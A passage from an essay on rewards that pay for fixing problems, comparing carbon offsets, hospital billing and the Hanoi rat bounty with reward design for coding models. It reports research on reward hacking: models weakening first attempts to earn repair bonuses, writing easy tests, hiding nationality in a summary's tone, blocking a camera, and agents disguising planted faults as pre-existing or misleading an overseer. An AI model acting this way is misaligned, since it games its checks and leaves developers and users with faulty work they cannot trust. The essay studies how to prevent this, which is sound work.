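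Evidence that plants gamed the CDM doesn't show that the scheme increased emissions overall. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) covers 12 CDM projects in China and Mexico. Credit limits stayed fixed while the industry grew, so plants also destroyed a lot of HFC-23 without earning anything for it.

In their middle scenario, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they wouldn't have emitted even without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without receiving credits. The two amounts almost exactly cancel out, but this depends on how fast emissions would have grown without the scheme, which nobody could observe. Under their other growth assumptions, the result ranges from a net increase in emissions of about 8,000 tonnes to a net reduction of 34,000.

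Even in the middle scenario, about 14% of the credits represented no real reduction. A payment can therefore lead people to create some problems while solving enough others to make up for them. The same could be true of an AI agent that plants a few bugs but repairs many more that it didn't cause.

### Hospitals that earn more from complications

Hospitals are a much weaker case, although the sums of money are striking. In *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances*, Eappen, Lane and colleagues (2013) compared the *contribution margin* on surgical patients with and without complications, using 2010 data from a non-profit system of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. The contribution margin is what a patient's treatment brings in minus the costs it adds, such as drugs and supplies. It leaves out fixed costs such as buildings.

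| Who pays | Margin without complications | Margin with complications |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare (public insurance, mainly for people over 65) | $1,880 | $3,629 |

Complications instead lowered the hospital's margin for patients who paid for themselves or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Infection Control Today's *Study Examines Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (2013).

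With a share of fixed costs included, the hospitals lost about $6,400 on the average patient with complications and made about $1,000 on the average patient without them. So complications are most profitable for a hospital with empty beds, because a full one has to give up other patients to treat them.

None of this is evidence that anyone caused a complication. A patient who gets an infection after surgery needs more treatment, and a hospital that charges for treatment will earn more whatever the cause. Patients with complications may also have been sicker to begin with, so the complication may not account for the whole difference in margin. To show that money affects complication rates, a researcher would have to find that complications are more common where hospitals earn more from them, among patients with similar health and operations.

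Deliberate harm is also an implausible explanation, because a surgeon or nurse who injured a patient on purpose would risk prison, while much of the extra money would go to the hospital.

More plausibly, hospitals do too little to prevent complications. Suppose a safety programme would prevent a complication in one of every hundred privately insured patients. At the margins in the table, the hospital would lose about $390 per patient, on top of the cost of the programme. A manager might put off the programme because the budget is tight, without wanting anyone to be hurt or even knowing these figures.

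Atul Gawande, a surgeon who co-wrote the study, similarly argues in Medical Xpress' *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit-margins* (2013) that hospitals "should gain, not lose, financially from reducing harm". Medicare already refuses to pay extra for some conditions that arise in hospital.

### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in Delhi

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague to the city, so they offered a bounty for killing them. The historian Michael Vann found records of the results by chance in a French colonial archive. In an interview with Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, he describes about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed each day from April to July. The count began at a few hundred a day, soon reached 7,000 to 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. By the last page it had fallen to zero.

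The forms alone are consistent with a successful campaign that ran out of rats to kill. Vann spent years piecing together the rest of the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

Hanoi officials paid a bounty of about a cent for each rat tail because they didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall. After about three months, they discovered tailless rats running around just outside the city. They then found people in suburban villages farming rats for the bounty, as Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Others were smuggling rats into the city from across northern Vietnam.

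Only the farms clearly fit the definition of a manufactured defect. The smugglers brought in a problem that already existed elsewhere, like an agent that closes more tickets by importing bugs from another team's code. People who cut off a tail and let the rat go claimed payment for a solution they hadn't provided, and the rat could still breed.

Vann's account is good evidence that people bred rats to collect the bounty. But it doesn't show how many of the tails came from farmed rats, so we can't tell from it whether the bounty increased or reduced the number of rats in Hanoi.

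In a better-known story, British officials in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred them, then released their snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. The story gave the "cobra effect" its name, but Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect* calls it "anecdotal, yet plausible". It illustrates the idea, but it isn't evidence unless someone finds records like those from Hanoi.

### What the cases have in common

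The table leaves out Delhi, because there are no reliable facts to compare.

| | HFC-23 plants in the CDM | Russian plants | Hospital complications | Hanoi rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per problem solved? | Yes, up to a yearly limit | Yes, without the earlier limits | Often, through charges for extra treatment | Yes, per tail |
| Could the payer see the starting level? | Partly, from the plants' own past figures | Yes, but the new method ignored it | Only roughly, from each patient's risk | No |
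| Was causing the problem cheap? | Yes | Yes | Not by sabotage, but neglect is cheap | Yes |
| Was the response deliberate? | Very likely at some plants | Very likely, but not proved | No evidence of any response | Yes, on the farms |
| Evidence that people caused the problem | Strong | Strong, with doubts about the data | None | Good, but without numbers |

All of these cases involve some form of payment for each problem solved, so that payment can't explain why they turned out differently. The expense, effort or risk of causing the problem is a better guide. Changing how a chemical process runs is cheap compared with €1.17 per kilogram, and rats breed without much help, but a surgeon who deliberately injures a patient could lose their career.

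Seeing the starting level also helps the payer, but only if the payment depends on it. In 2011, the records of the Russian plants' past waste still existed but stopped limiting the credits. The seller must also be unable to change the starting level beforehand, which is why the CDM's baseline years were a weak point.

Neglect may matter more than sabotage because it takes less work and is harder to prove. A mechanic who breaks a sound part has to do extra work and might get caught, while skipping a check saves work. If the check would have taken €1 worth of time and the later repair earns a profit of €2, the mechanic gains €3 by skipping it. Skipping the check would still save €1 even if the repair earned nothing, so an observer who sees the skipped check can't tell whether the payment for repairs influenced the mechanic.

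The same question arose about the waste-gas plants. DuPont argued that the CDM should give credits only up to the lowest waste rate in the world, and project owners replied that their plants couldn't match it. A waste rate of 3% might therefore have seemed the best that older equipment could do. But one plant reached 1.1%, lower than DuPont's own figure, during a period when it earned nothing from waste.

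## Does it help to pay only for the final result, or to charge for the damage?

The carbon scheme paid plants for each tonne of waste gas they destroyed, and the plants made less of the gas when it stopped earning them credits. Changing what people are paid for can therefore change how many problems they cause. Instead of paying per tonne, a buyer could pay only if the problem gets solved, pay the same price whatever turns out to be wrong, or refuse to pay for harm that the seller caused. A developer can write a version of each rule into a reward formula, but some of the conditions that make these rules work among people are missing in training.

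### Making sellers solve the problem

In the standard theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep sellers honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market with 936 students, using the costs and values from the earlier worked example. The students traded for real money over 16 rounds, in groups of four sellers and four customers. The researchers created 16 versions of the market by switching four features on or off. These were liability, verifiability, customers' ability to recognise a seller they had met before, and their ability to choose among the four sellers instead of being assigned one.

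The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each version achieved, where 0% means people earned no more than they would have by staying out of the market.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, anonymous | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Assigned seller, recognisable | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Choice of sellers, anonymous | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
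| Choice of sellers, recognisable | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. When customers were assigned to anonymous sellers, it raised the share who traded from 45% to 82%. Verifiability had almost no effect in those markets. Sellers undertreated 60% of the customers with a major problem when it was the only rule, and 53% when there was no rule.

Verifiability was supposed to work through equal profit margins on the two treatments, but only about 4% of the price lists had them. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which would split the gains equally between an honest seller and the customer. But at those prices the seller makes a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, and so earns more by undertreating.

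Even when sellers offered prices with equal margins, they gave about 40% of customers with a minor problem the expensive treatment. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 either way, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. Overtreating therefore makes their gains equal without reducing the seller's earnings. A training algorithm has no such envy, but it also lacks the sense of fairness that can keep people honest. In the market with no rules, 27% of the human sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they could have earned more by cheating.

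Reputation mostly helped sellers. When sellers were assigned and neither rule was in force, letting customers recognise a seller raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging, but undertreatment stayed about the same (56% against 53%). Customers could remember only their own experience, and a customer with a minor problem never found out whether the seller would have cheated on a major one. Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought more customers into the market, but without liability most of the possible gain was still lost.

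In the experiment, liability meant that the software didn't let a seller give the cheap treatment for a major problem. The size of the effect therefore applies to a market where undertreatment is impossible, and the experiment doesn't show how well a fine or the threat of a lawsuit would prevent it. Dulleck and colleagues add that real liability needs an outcome that a court can check, which is difficult when, for example, a patient says the pain hasn't gone away. The outcome may also depend on what the customer does afterwards.

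A coding agent's tests come closer to the laboratory rule than most courts do, since the agent can be denied any reward until every test passes. But a fault that no test covers is like the patient's pain, because the user may notice it even though it doesn't affect the score.

Liability alone doesn't stop a mechanic from wrecking an engine and then replacing it. Whether this is profitable depends on how the repair price varies with the fault.

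### Flat prices with and without a guarantee

A flat price removes the reason to exaggerate or worsen a problem, but the seller also collects the same amount for doing too little.

The students' price lists give some evidence of both effects. Under verifiability alone, many lists had similar prices for the two treatments, such as 7 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 5 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Undertreatment in these markets was 60%. When both rules applied, the prices were even closer together. The two most common lists were 7 and 8 (35% of lists) and 8 for either treatment (27%). Sellers couldn't undertreat, and they overtreated only 3% of the customers who had a minor problem. The market achieved 81% of the possible gain, compared with 16% without liability.

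This result fits the theory well, since flat prices worked when something else guaranteed that the seller would solve the problem and worked badly without that guarantee. But the sellers chose their own prices and might have behaved differently under prices that someone else set, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flat fees.

Final-state reward gives the agent a fixed amount if the program works at the end, and nothing otherwise. Breaking the program and then fixing it therefore earns the same as leaving it alone. Under whole-trajectory credit, this removes the incentive to create defects within an episode, provided that the test of the final state is sound. However, the agent still isn't penalized for careless early faults if it repairs them in time.

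### Why a model may not learn to repair

Rewarding only the final result has another drawback in training, which Cho and colleagues found when they varied w in the total reward (r2 − r1) + w · r1, where r1 and r2 are the scores of the first and second answers. For any given second answer, a better first answer lowers the total when w is below 1 and raises it when w is above 1. At w = 1 the total is just r2, so the first answer's score makes no difference.

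| w | Right both times | Wrong, then right | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The total often rose because first answers got worse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | First answers held up and second answers beat them |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The model didn't learn to correct itself |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Training became unstable |

The last row adds the two scores, so an early mistake lowers the total. Cho and colleagues attribute the instability to credit assignment, because the total doesn't show which of the two answers earned it. That is also true of the other rows, so there may be a simpler cause. Their algorithm compares each total with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread, so larger totals produce larger updates. A smaller learning rate might have fixed the instability.

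The first and third rows show the trade-off most clearly. Rewarding only improvement encourages the model to make its first answer worse. Rewarding only the final answer removes that incentive, but the model may then just repeat its first answer, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' early runs, and never learn to correct its mistakes.

Flat fees lead to undertreatment for a different reason. A mechanic on a flat fee knows how to do the bigger repair but skips it to save money. The model fails to learn revision because nothing in the reward favours revision over repetition. It gains nothing from this failure unless the formula penalises long answers. Reducing any penalty on revision would therefore not help much, but having the model practise revising answers that really are wrong might.

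No single value of w strikes the right balance for every model. With w = 0.5, second answers on the same set of Python problems were more accurate than first answers by 9.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The gap was only 2.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B, but 57.2% of its first answers were right, more than for either of the others. Llama mostly got better at first answers, while the other two also became good at revising, so a developer can't assume that a weight copied from another paper will have the same effect.

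### Adding up the scores or taking the best one

An agent that can keep improving its work, such as one trying to make a program faster, has no single moment of success. Baronio and colleagues therefore had to decide how to credit a draft for the success of later versions. They compared the discounted sum described earlier with a rule that credits each turn with the best single score from that turn onwards, discounted by how many turns away it was. They tested both rules with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8.

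The two formulas treat a faulty draft differently. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program, and an incorrect one scored 0. Suppose the second version runs four times as fast as the reference and scores 4.3. At γ = 0.4, the first turn receives 0.4 × 4.3 = 1.72 from that score.

| First version | Credit to the first turn: sum | Credit to the first turn: best score |
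|---|---|---|
| Correct, as fast as the reference (1.3) | 1.3 + 1.72 = 3.02 | 1.72 |
| Incorrect (0) | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The sum always includes the draft's own score, whereas the best-score rule gives a correct draft no extra reward once a much better version follows it. Neither formula rewards an incorrect draft more than a correct one, but the best-score rule can leave the draft's fault unpenalized, just as final-state reward does.

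The sum with γ = 0.4 led to weaker first attempts, while taking the best score with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had only a few turns, even though this arithmetic suggests that the sum should have protected first attempts better. Evidently, something besides the formula's incentives also shapes first attempts. The discount factor also affects how noisy each turn's credit is, and the comparison seems too small to separate these effects.

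The harm to first attempts was modest in any case. Baronio and colleagues gave the finished multi-turn model 128 independent single attempts at each problem and kept the best. It found a correct program for 76% of problems, compared with 73% for a model trained only on single attempts, but its programs ran at 0.65 times the reference speed against 0.70. When they instead arranged the 128 attempts as 16 runs of eight turns, both models solved 82% of problems, but the multi-turn model reached 1.10 times the reference speed and the other only 0.85. A developer who expects users to let the model revise would probably accept slightly slower programs on single attempts in exchange for faster ones after revision.

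### Paying mainly for the first attempt

A more direct way to protect first attempts is to make them most of the reward. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, did this for a model that writes code for graphics processors, including those of their employer, the chip maker Moore Threads. The model has up to three turns, and the episode stops as soon as its code passes every check. Their formula, called PrimeEcho, is

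total = α · (first score) + (1 − α) · (best score) + early bonus

with α = 0.75. The early bonus is largest for succeeding on the first turn, smaller for succeeding on the second, and zero after that.

A correct program scores 1 plus a bonus for speed, and one that crashes scores −1. Without the speed and early bonuses, a model whose first program is correct earns 1. One that crashes and then succeeds earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. The crash lowers the reward by 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct program. With α = 0, only the best score would count, and the crash would lower the reward by no more than the difference between the two early bonuses.

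Stopping the episode at the first success leaves one possible reason to fail on purpose. A model that submits a correct but slow program gets no chance to make it faster, so it might submit a broken one first to get another turn. At α = 0.75, this would be worthwhile only if the later program earned a speed bonus of more than 6, several times the reward for being correct. This weakness matters much more for formulas that put less weight on the first attempt.

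On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, the 27-billion-parameter model got 88.6% of single attempts right after training with PrimeEcho and 83.5% after training without it. Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the weight on first attempts matters. The result is good evidence that the formula helps, but not that training without it taught the model to plant faults. Even without PrimeEcho, the model improved on the 79.4% it had scored before any reinforcement learning. It had also trained on single attempts before the multi-turn stage, so it may have risen above 83.5% and then lost some of that accuracy. A score taken between the two stages would show whether it did.

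PrimeEcho protects first attempts by training the model only on what it wrote in the first turn. Later turns are used only to help score that attempt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore gets no direct training in fixing bugs.

A separate method, Buffered Dynamic Retry, recovers some of it. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the system stores one of the failed programs with its error message. Later it occasionally gives the model that program as a new task, and this time it trains the model on the whole repair. It does so only late in training and for a small share of tasks, because too much repair practice might make the model rely on feedback.

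This nearly avoids the trade-off. The model practises on its own real faults, but the broken program is part of the question, so the attempt that broke it gets no reward for the fix. A shared first version had the same advantage in the chart experiments. In short runs, the retry method raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts from 59.6% to 62.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.2% to 74.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Those gains are small, but removing the method from the full training of the largest model lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 88.6% to 83.2%, about as much as removing PrimeEcho did.

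The method is also an outer loop, since the model's failures decide which repair tasks it gets next. GRPO gives no advantage to any attempt in a group where every attempt scores −1, so failing earns no reward then or later. A developer who chose between model versions by counting successful repairs would remove this protection.

### Making every extra turn cost something

A developer can also reduce the reward with each turn the agent needs. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train models that turn questions into SQL database queries. If a query gives the wrong result, the model receives hints about which parts are wrong and can try again, up to a total of four turns. The reward for a correct result starts at 2 and halves with each further turn.

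The formula has three other parts. The model earns 0.5 for using the required format. It earns 0.5 if its first and last queries both run, 0.25 if only the last one runs, and loses 0.25 if only the first one does. The third part scores how closely each of these queries resembles the correct one, from 0 to 1. The model earns d, the increase in that score from the first query to the last, or loses 0.25 if the score doesn't increase.

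Taken literally, that last rule also charges a model that is right at once, since a single query can't improve on itself. The published weights then give these totals for a model whose queries all run:

| Right result on | With halving | Without halving |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Second turn | 2 + d | 3 + d |
| Fourth turn | 1.25 + d | 3 + d |

With halving, a wrong first query earns more reward than a right one only if d is above 0.75, which means it has almost nothing in common with the right query. Without halving, any wrong query that the model later improves and corrects earns more than a right one, even if the correction takes until the fourth turn.

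Zhang and colleagues ran the version without halving as one of their ablations. They tested the models without hints or second attempts and took the most common result of eight tries. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on two standard sets of questions.

| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| Single answers only | 61.2% | 84.8% |
| Several turns, with halving | 64.3% | 87.1% |
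| Several turns, without halving | 47.5% | 61.3% |

The model trained without halving scored more than 18 points lower on Spider than the untrained model. During training, the number of turns it used fell at first and then climbed back to a high level. Its reward kept going up, so someone watching the reward would have thought that training was going well.

This is one of the largest drops in first-attempt performance in any of these experiments, and the arithmetic gives a clear reason for it, but it isn't certain that the model was manufacturing defects. Zhang and colleagues think the model came to depend on the hints because nothing pushed it to be right early, which would make its first queries careless. The hints may also have been useful in themselves. The system writes them by comparing the model's query with the correct one, so submitting a wrong query reveals information from the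 answer key. A model might submit a poor query to get the hints even if the formula didn't reward improvement.

It would help to separate these explanations if the researchers did another run without the halving or the reward for improvement, so that a right result earned the same on any turn. If the first queries were still just as bad, that would suggest carelessness or the value of the hints as the cause. If they were much better, that would suggest the reward for improvement.

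With halving, the model beat single-answer training by about three points on BIRD and two on Spider. So practice at correction can improve first attempts when the penalty for answering correctly late is large enough. The weights in the table suggest that the penalty was only just large enough, and that a model could still gain a little if it could reliably write a useless query followed by a perfect one. Removing the penalty on a correct first query would eliminate that gain.

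Halving the reward each turn suits tasks with a handful of turns, but in a software task of 64 turns it would shrink the reward for success to practically nothing. A reduction of 1% per turn would leave about half of the reward after 64 turns, but then a fault that takes one turn to fix lowers the reward by only 1%, and even a tiny repair bonus outweighs that. The reduction also depends on the time taken, not the damage done. An agent loses the same share of the reward whether it spends a turn fixing a fault it planted, fixing an honest mistake, or checking its work, so in a long task it could learn to skip the check.

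### Refusing to pay for harm the seller caused

Charging for the damage itself avoids that problem, and American hospitals provide a large test. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses. A complication could raise that amount, so the hospital might earn more from a patient it had harmed. In October 2008, Medicare stopped counting certain complications when setting the payment, unless the patient already had them on arrival. These include some infections from catheters, severe pressure sores and injuries from falls.

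Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, examined whether the rule affected infection rates. They used infections that hospitals' own infection-control staff had recorded for surveillance rather than diagnoses on bills, so their figures were less sensitive to changes in billing. Infections from catheters were already falling before the rule and kept falling at much the same pace afterward, with no sign that the rule had sped up the decline.

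The lost payment may have been too small to matter. Many of these patients had another serious condition that already put them in the better-paid group, so the hospital lost nothing when Medicare ignored the infection. Preventing infections also takes staff and effort, and the nurse who looks after a catheter doesn't see the bill.

Neither explanation applies to a model in training. The developer can make the penalty as large as it likes, and the training update directly changes whatever produced the fault. Training algorithms also respond to much smaller incentives than hospital managers do, as the chart model did to a bonus of 0.1. The rule's apparent failure to reduce infections is therefore weak evidence against penalizing new faults when designing rewards.

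The way hospitals recorded infections is a more serious warning. Medicare relies on the hospital itself to report whether a condition was present on admission, and a hospital that says it was keeps the payment. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Bastani, Goh and Bayati, 2019) compared states with stricter and looser rules on reporting harm that occurs in hospitals, and found patterns that strongly suggest hospitals recorded some infections as present on admission when patients had caught them in the hospital. This needn't be fraud, since a doctor who isn't sure when an infection began still has to record an answer, and one answer costs the hospital money. More careful testing on arrival would also raise the number of infections recorded as already present, while making the record more accurate.

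### Who keeps the record of the starting state?

A penalty for new faults has the same weak point. To know that a fault is new, someone has to know that it wasn't there before. Suppose an agent takes over a program in which 4 of 100 tests fail. The scoring rule adds 1 for every failing test that passes at the end and subtracts 1 for every passing test that fails at the end. The agent's total depends on when the developer records which tests were passing:

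| What the agent does | Record made before the agent starts | Record made after its first changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks three tests and leaves them broken | −3 | 0 |
| Breaks three tests, then fixes them | 0 | +3 |

The agent never gains by breaking things with the early record, but with the late one it gains 3 by making its own damage look as if it had always been there. It escapes the charge if it leaves the faults alone and collects the reward if it repairs them. SCoRe's repair bonus has this flaw because it measures progress from an answer the model wrote. The penalty in Progress-SQL for ending with a query that no longer runs has the same flaw, since the model also writes the first query.

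An agent could benefit without falsifying anything. It could make its first edits before running the tests, then report the failures they caused as existing problems. It could remove a test that would have passed at the start, or change it so the old program fails too. If the developer asks the agent to list known issues before it begins, a long, vague list protects it from blame later, much as a hospital protects itself by recording many conditions when it admits a patient. Training could strengthen any of these habits by accident.

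This is easier to prevent in software than in medicine, because a developer can go back and test old code, while a hospital can't go back and examine a patient as they were on admission. Programmers already keep old versions of their code, so the developer can store a copy that the agent can't alter and run the tests on it before the agent starts. If a user finds a bug in June that no test covers, the developer can write a test for it and run it on the version from before the agent's work in March. If the old version passes, the bug is new.

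The record also has to be detailed enough. If a program is already failing, a single pass-or-fail score for the whole program doesn't change when the agent breaks something else in it. Cho and colleagues compared such a score with the share of tests passed. On their main set of Python problems, 45.0% of first answers were right under both scores. With the finer score, the model broke 1.9% of tests between its first and second answers, compared with 3.4% with the pass-or-fail score, and 54.2% of its second answers were right, compared with 51.2%. The finer score fell with each newly broken test, which seems to have made the model more careful.

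When several agents or people work on the same code, a single copy from the start of the month can't show who introduced a fault, so the developer needs copies from before and after each agent's work. Even then, two changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault together, and penalizing the second agent for it would be somewhat arbitrary.

A heavy charge for new faults can also lead to undertreatment. An agent that changes nothing can't break anything, and Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits when it could lose reward over code it had written. The reward for finishing the job has to be large enough to make a careful attempt worth the risk. In the example above, an agent that can fix all four failing tests, but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking 20 others, still gains 2 on average by trying. If the developer raises the charge to 3 per broken test, the same attempt loses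 2 on average, and the agent does best by changing nothing.

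## Does it help to separate the roles or to audit the agent?

A penalty for new faults has to be high enough to deter damage but low enough that the agent still attempts risky repairs. A buyer can avoid some of this trade-off by changing who does the work and who checks it. For example, a driver can have one garage inspect the car and another repair it, or ask a second mechanic whether the first was right. Developers can do something similar in training, though not always for the same reasons.

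### Splitting diagnosis from repair

A mechanic who only inspects cars, for a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, gains nothing from a false diagnosis. But a second mechanic then has to examine the car from scratch to repair it. In the earlier worked example, honest treatment creates an average value of 6 per customer, compared with 3 if the seller always gives the cheap treatment and 4 if the seller always gives the expensive one. Separating diagnosis from repair is therefore worthwhile if the duplicated work costs less than 3 per customer where sellers would otherwise undertreat, or less than 2 where they would overtreat.

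Medicine provides a test of separating the roles, because doctors in some places profit from the drugs they prescribe. Buying the drugs elsewhere separates prescribing from dispensing for one visit, and in Lu's study of Chinese hospitals this was enough to stop doctors from writing more expensive prescriptions for insured patients. A law that separated the two everywhere might work less well, since a clinic could take a commission from a nearby pharmacy and the doctor would again gain from each prescription.

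But splitting diagnosis from repair doesn't stop a mechanic from causing faults. An honest inspector will confirm that a part is broken even if the mechanic broke it last month, and the mechanic profits if the customer returns to the same garage. To remove that incentive, the repair has to go to someone else. Suppose a repair has a margin of 2, breaking a part costs the mechanic 0.5, and the inspector sends each car to a garage at random. Breaking the part brings in 0.67 on average with three garages, which makes it worthwhile, but only 0.4 with five, which is less than it costs. The damage creates the same amount of work however many garages there are, so if every garage damaged cars, they would all gain from one another's sabotage.

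### Cutting the credit path

In training, the equivalent of sending the car elsewhere is to ensure that whatever causes a fault never receives the reward for repairing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward the agent is trying to maximise.

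In the median example, the path runs from the first attempt to the missing case, then to the repair, and finally to the repair bonus. If the bonus counts towards the return of the first attempt, the path is complete. A developer can cut it in several ways:

| Method | What the first attempt earns | What could restore the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the code and another repairs it | A reward for its own quality | Paying both models from a shared total |
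| Training starts from a frozen first attempt | Nothing, because only the repair is trained | Later training of both turns with a repair bonus |
| Short-sighted credit (γ = 0) | A reward for its own quality | Selecting between agents by their total reward |

Tang and colleagues' shared-first-turn training used a frozen first attempt, and SCoRe used short-sighted credit. Using two models takes the most work, because the repairer has to read code that the writer has already processed. It is also easy to separate the roles only partly. In Wei and colleagues' self-play, the injector and the solver earned separate rewards but shared weights, so what the model learned in one role could still affect the other.

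Everitt and colleagues point out that such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one, because a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The diagram also has to include everything that shapes the agent. For example, a diagram of just the ordinary training of Krueger and colleagues' agents would have left out the incentive to cooperate that came from the outer loop.

### MONA

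Short-sighted credit has a practical drawback. Baronio and colleagues found that it gave nothing to a poor early version that led to a good later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

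The reward for a step doesn't include any reward from later steps. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, has to judge the step without seeing what follows from it.

Suppose a coding agent can start with a quick patch that passes 60% of the tests, or reorganise the program so that only 20% pass for now but the rest become easy to fix. The overseer gives the patch an approval score of 0.1 and the reorganisation 0.7. Adding these to the share of tests passed gives 0.7 for the patch and 0.9 for the reorganisation, so training favours the better plan. If the agent instead leaves out a case it could have handled, it passes fewer tests and the overseer has no reason to approve. The reward for adding the case later goes only to the later step.

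Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

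The model used easy tests in its first step to set itself an easier problem for the second. The incentive is similar to the one for manufacturing defects, although the tests contain no fault that the model later repairs. MONA removed this incentive even though the overseer wasn't checking for easy tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never named the nationality but described the same finances more critically for some nationalities than for others, and its decisions followed that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the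 ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' released data, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

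### Why a separate second model wasn't enough

The loan experiment also shows what can go wrong when a developer splits a task between two models. Instead of asking an overseer to judge each summary, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The model that wrote the summaries could no longer coordinate with itself, because the frozen model now made the decisions. It still learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

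The same could happen with code. Suppose one model writes a program, a frozen model repairs it, and the writer's reward includes the improvement. The writer would then get more reward by leaving faults that the repairer is good at fixing, even though the repairer never learns. Separating the roles removes this incentive only if the writer's reward doesn't depend on what the repairer achieves.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a slightly riskier version that allows more kinds of plan, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real result and passes the reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

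### What MONA costs

A MONA agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In software, a MONA agent could miss an unusual design that works even though nobody expected it to. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, although agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

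A good overseer may also be hard to build. In the original grid experiment, approval came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour's value. Heath replaced that calculation with a model that had to learn which actions to approve. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the low figure to too little training. The short training also makes the lack of cheating less reassuring, because an agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole may not have learned to block a camera either.

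MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. ReflexiCoder wrote its first program, its reflection and its correction in one response, so a developer who treated the response as one step would still be rewarding the fault and the repair together. The steps have to be short enough to separate the fault from the repair. Developers can also credit each step with rewards from a few steps ahead, which usually improves the agent's performance, but even a horizon of two turns would let the reward for a repair count towards the turn that caused the fault.

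Finally, the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer. It could win approval for a faulty draft by presenting it as the start of a clever redesign.

### A second opinion

A customer who doubts a diagnosis can ask another mechanic. Suppose a mechanic earns a margin of 1 on a minor repair and 2 on a major one, but loses the customer if an honest second mechanic contradicts the advice. If a share s of customers get a second opinion, the mechanic earns 2(1 − s) on average by exaggerating a minor problem and 1 by diagnosing it honestly. Honesty is therefore more profitable when more than half of customers get a second opinion.

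This depends on the mechanic expecting the second opinion to be reliable. The dentists in Zurich recommended an unnecessary filling about as often whether or not they were told that the X-ray had also gone to an advice website.

A second opinion helps catch problems that an agent exaggerates or invents, but not ones it creates. A second model that reviews an agent's bug reports can reject a false one, but it will confirm a bug that the agent planted. To catch a planted bug, the reviewer would need to see the code from before the agent started work. It should also be a different model, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

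### When sellers have a reputation to protect

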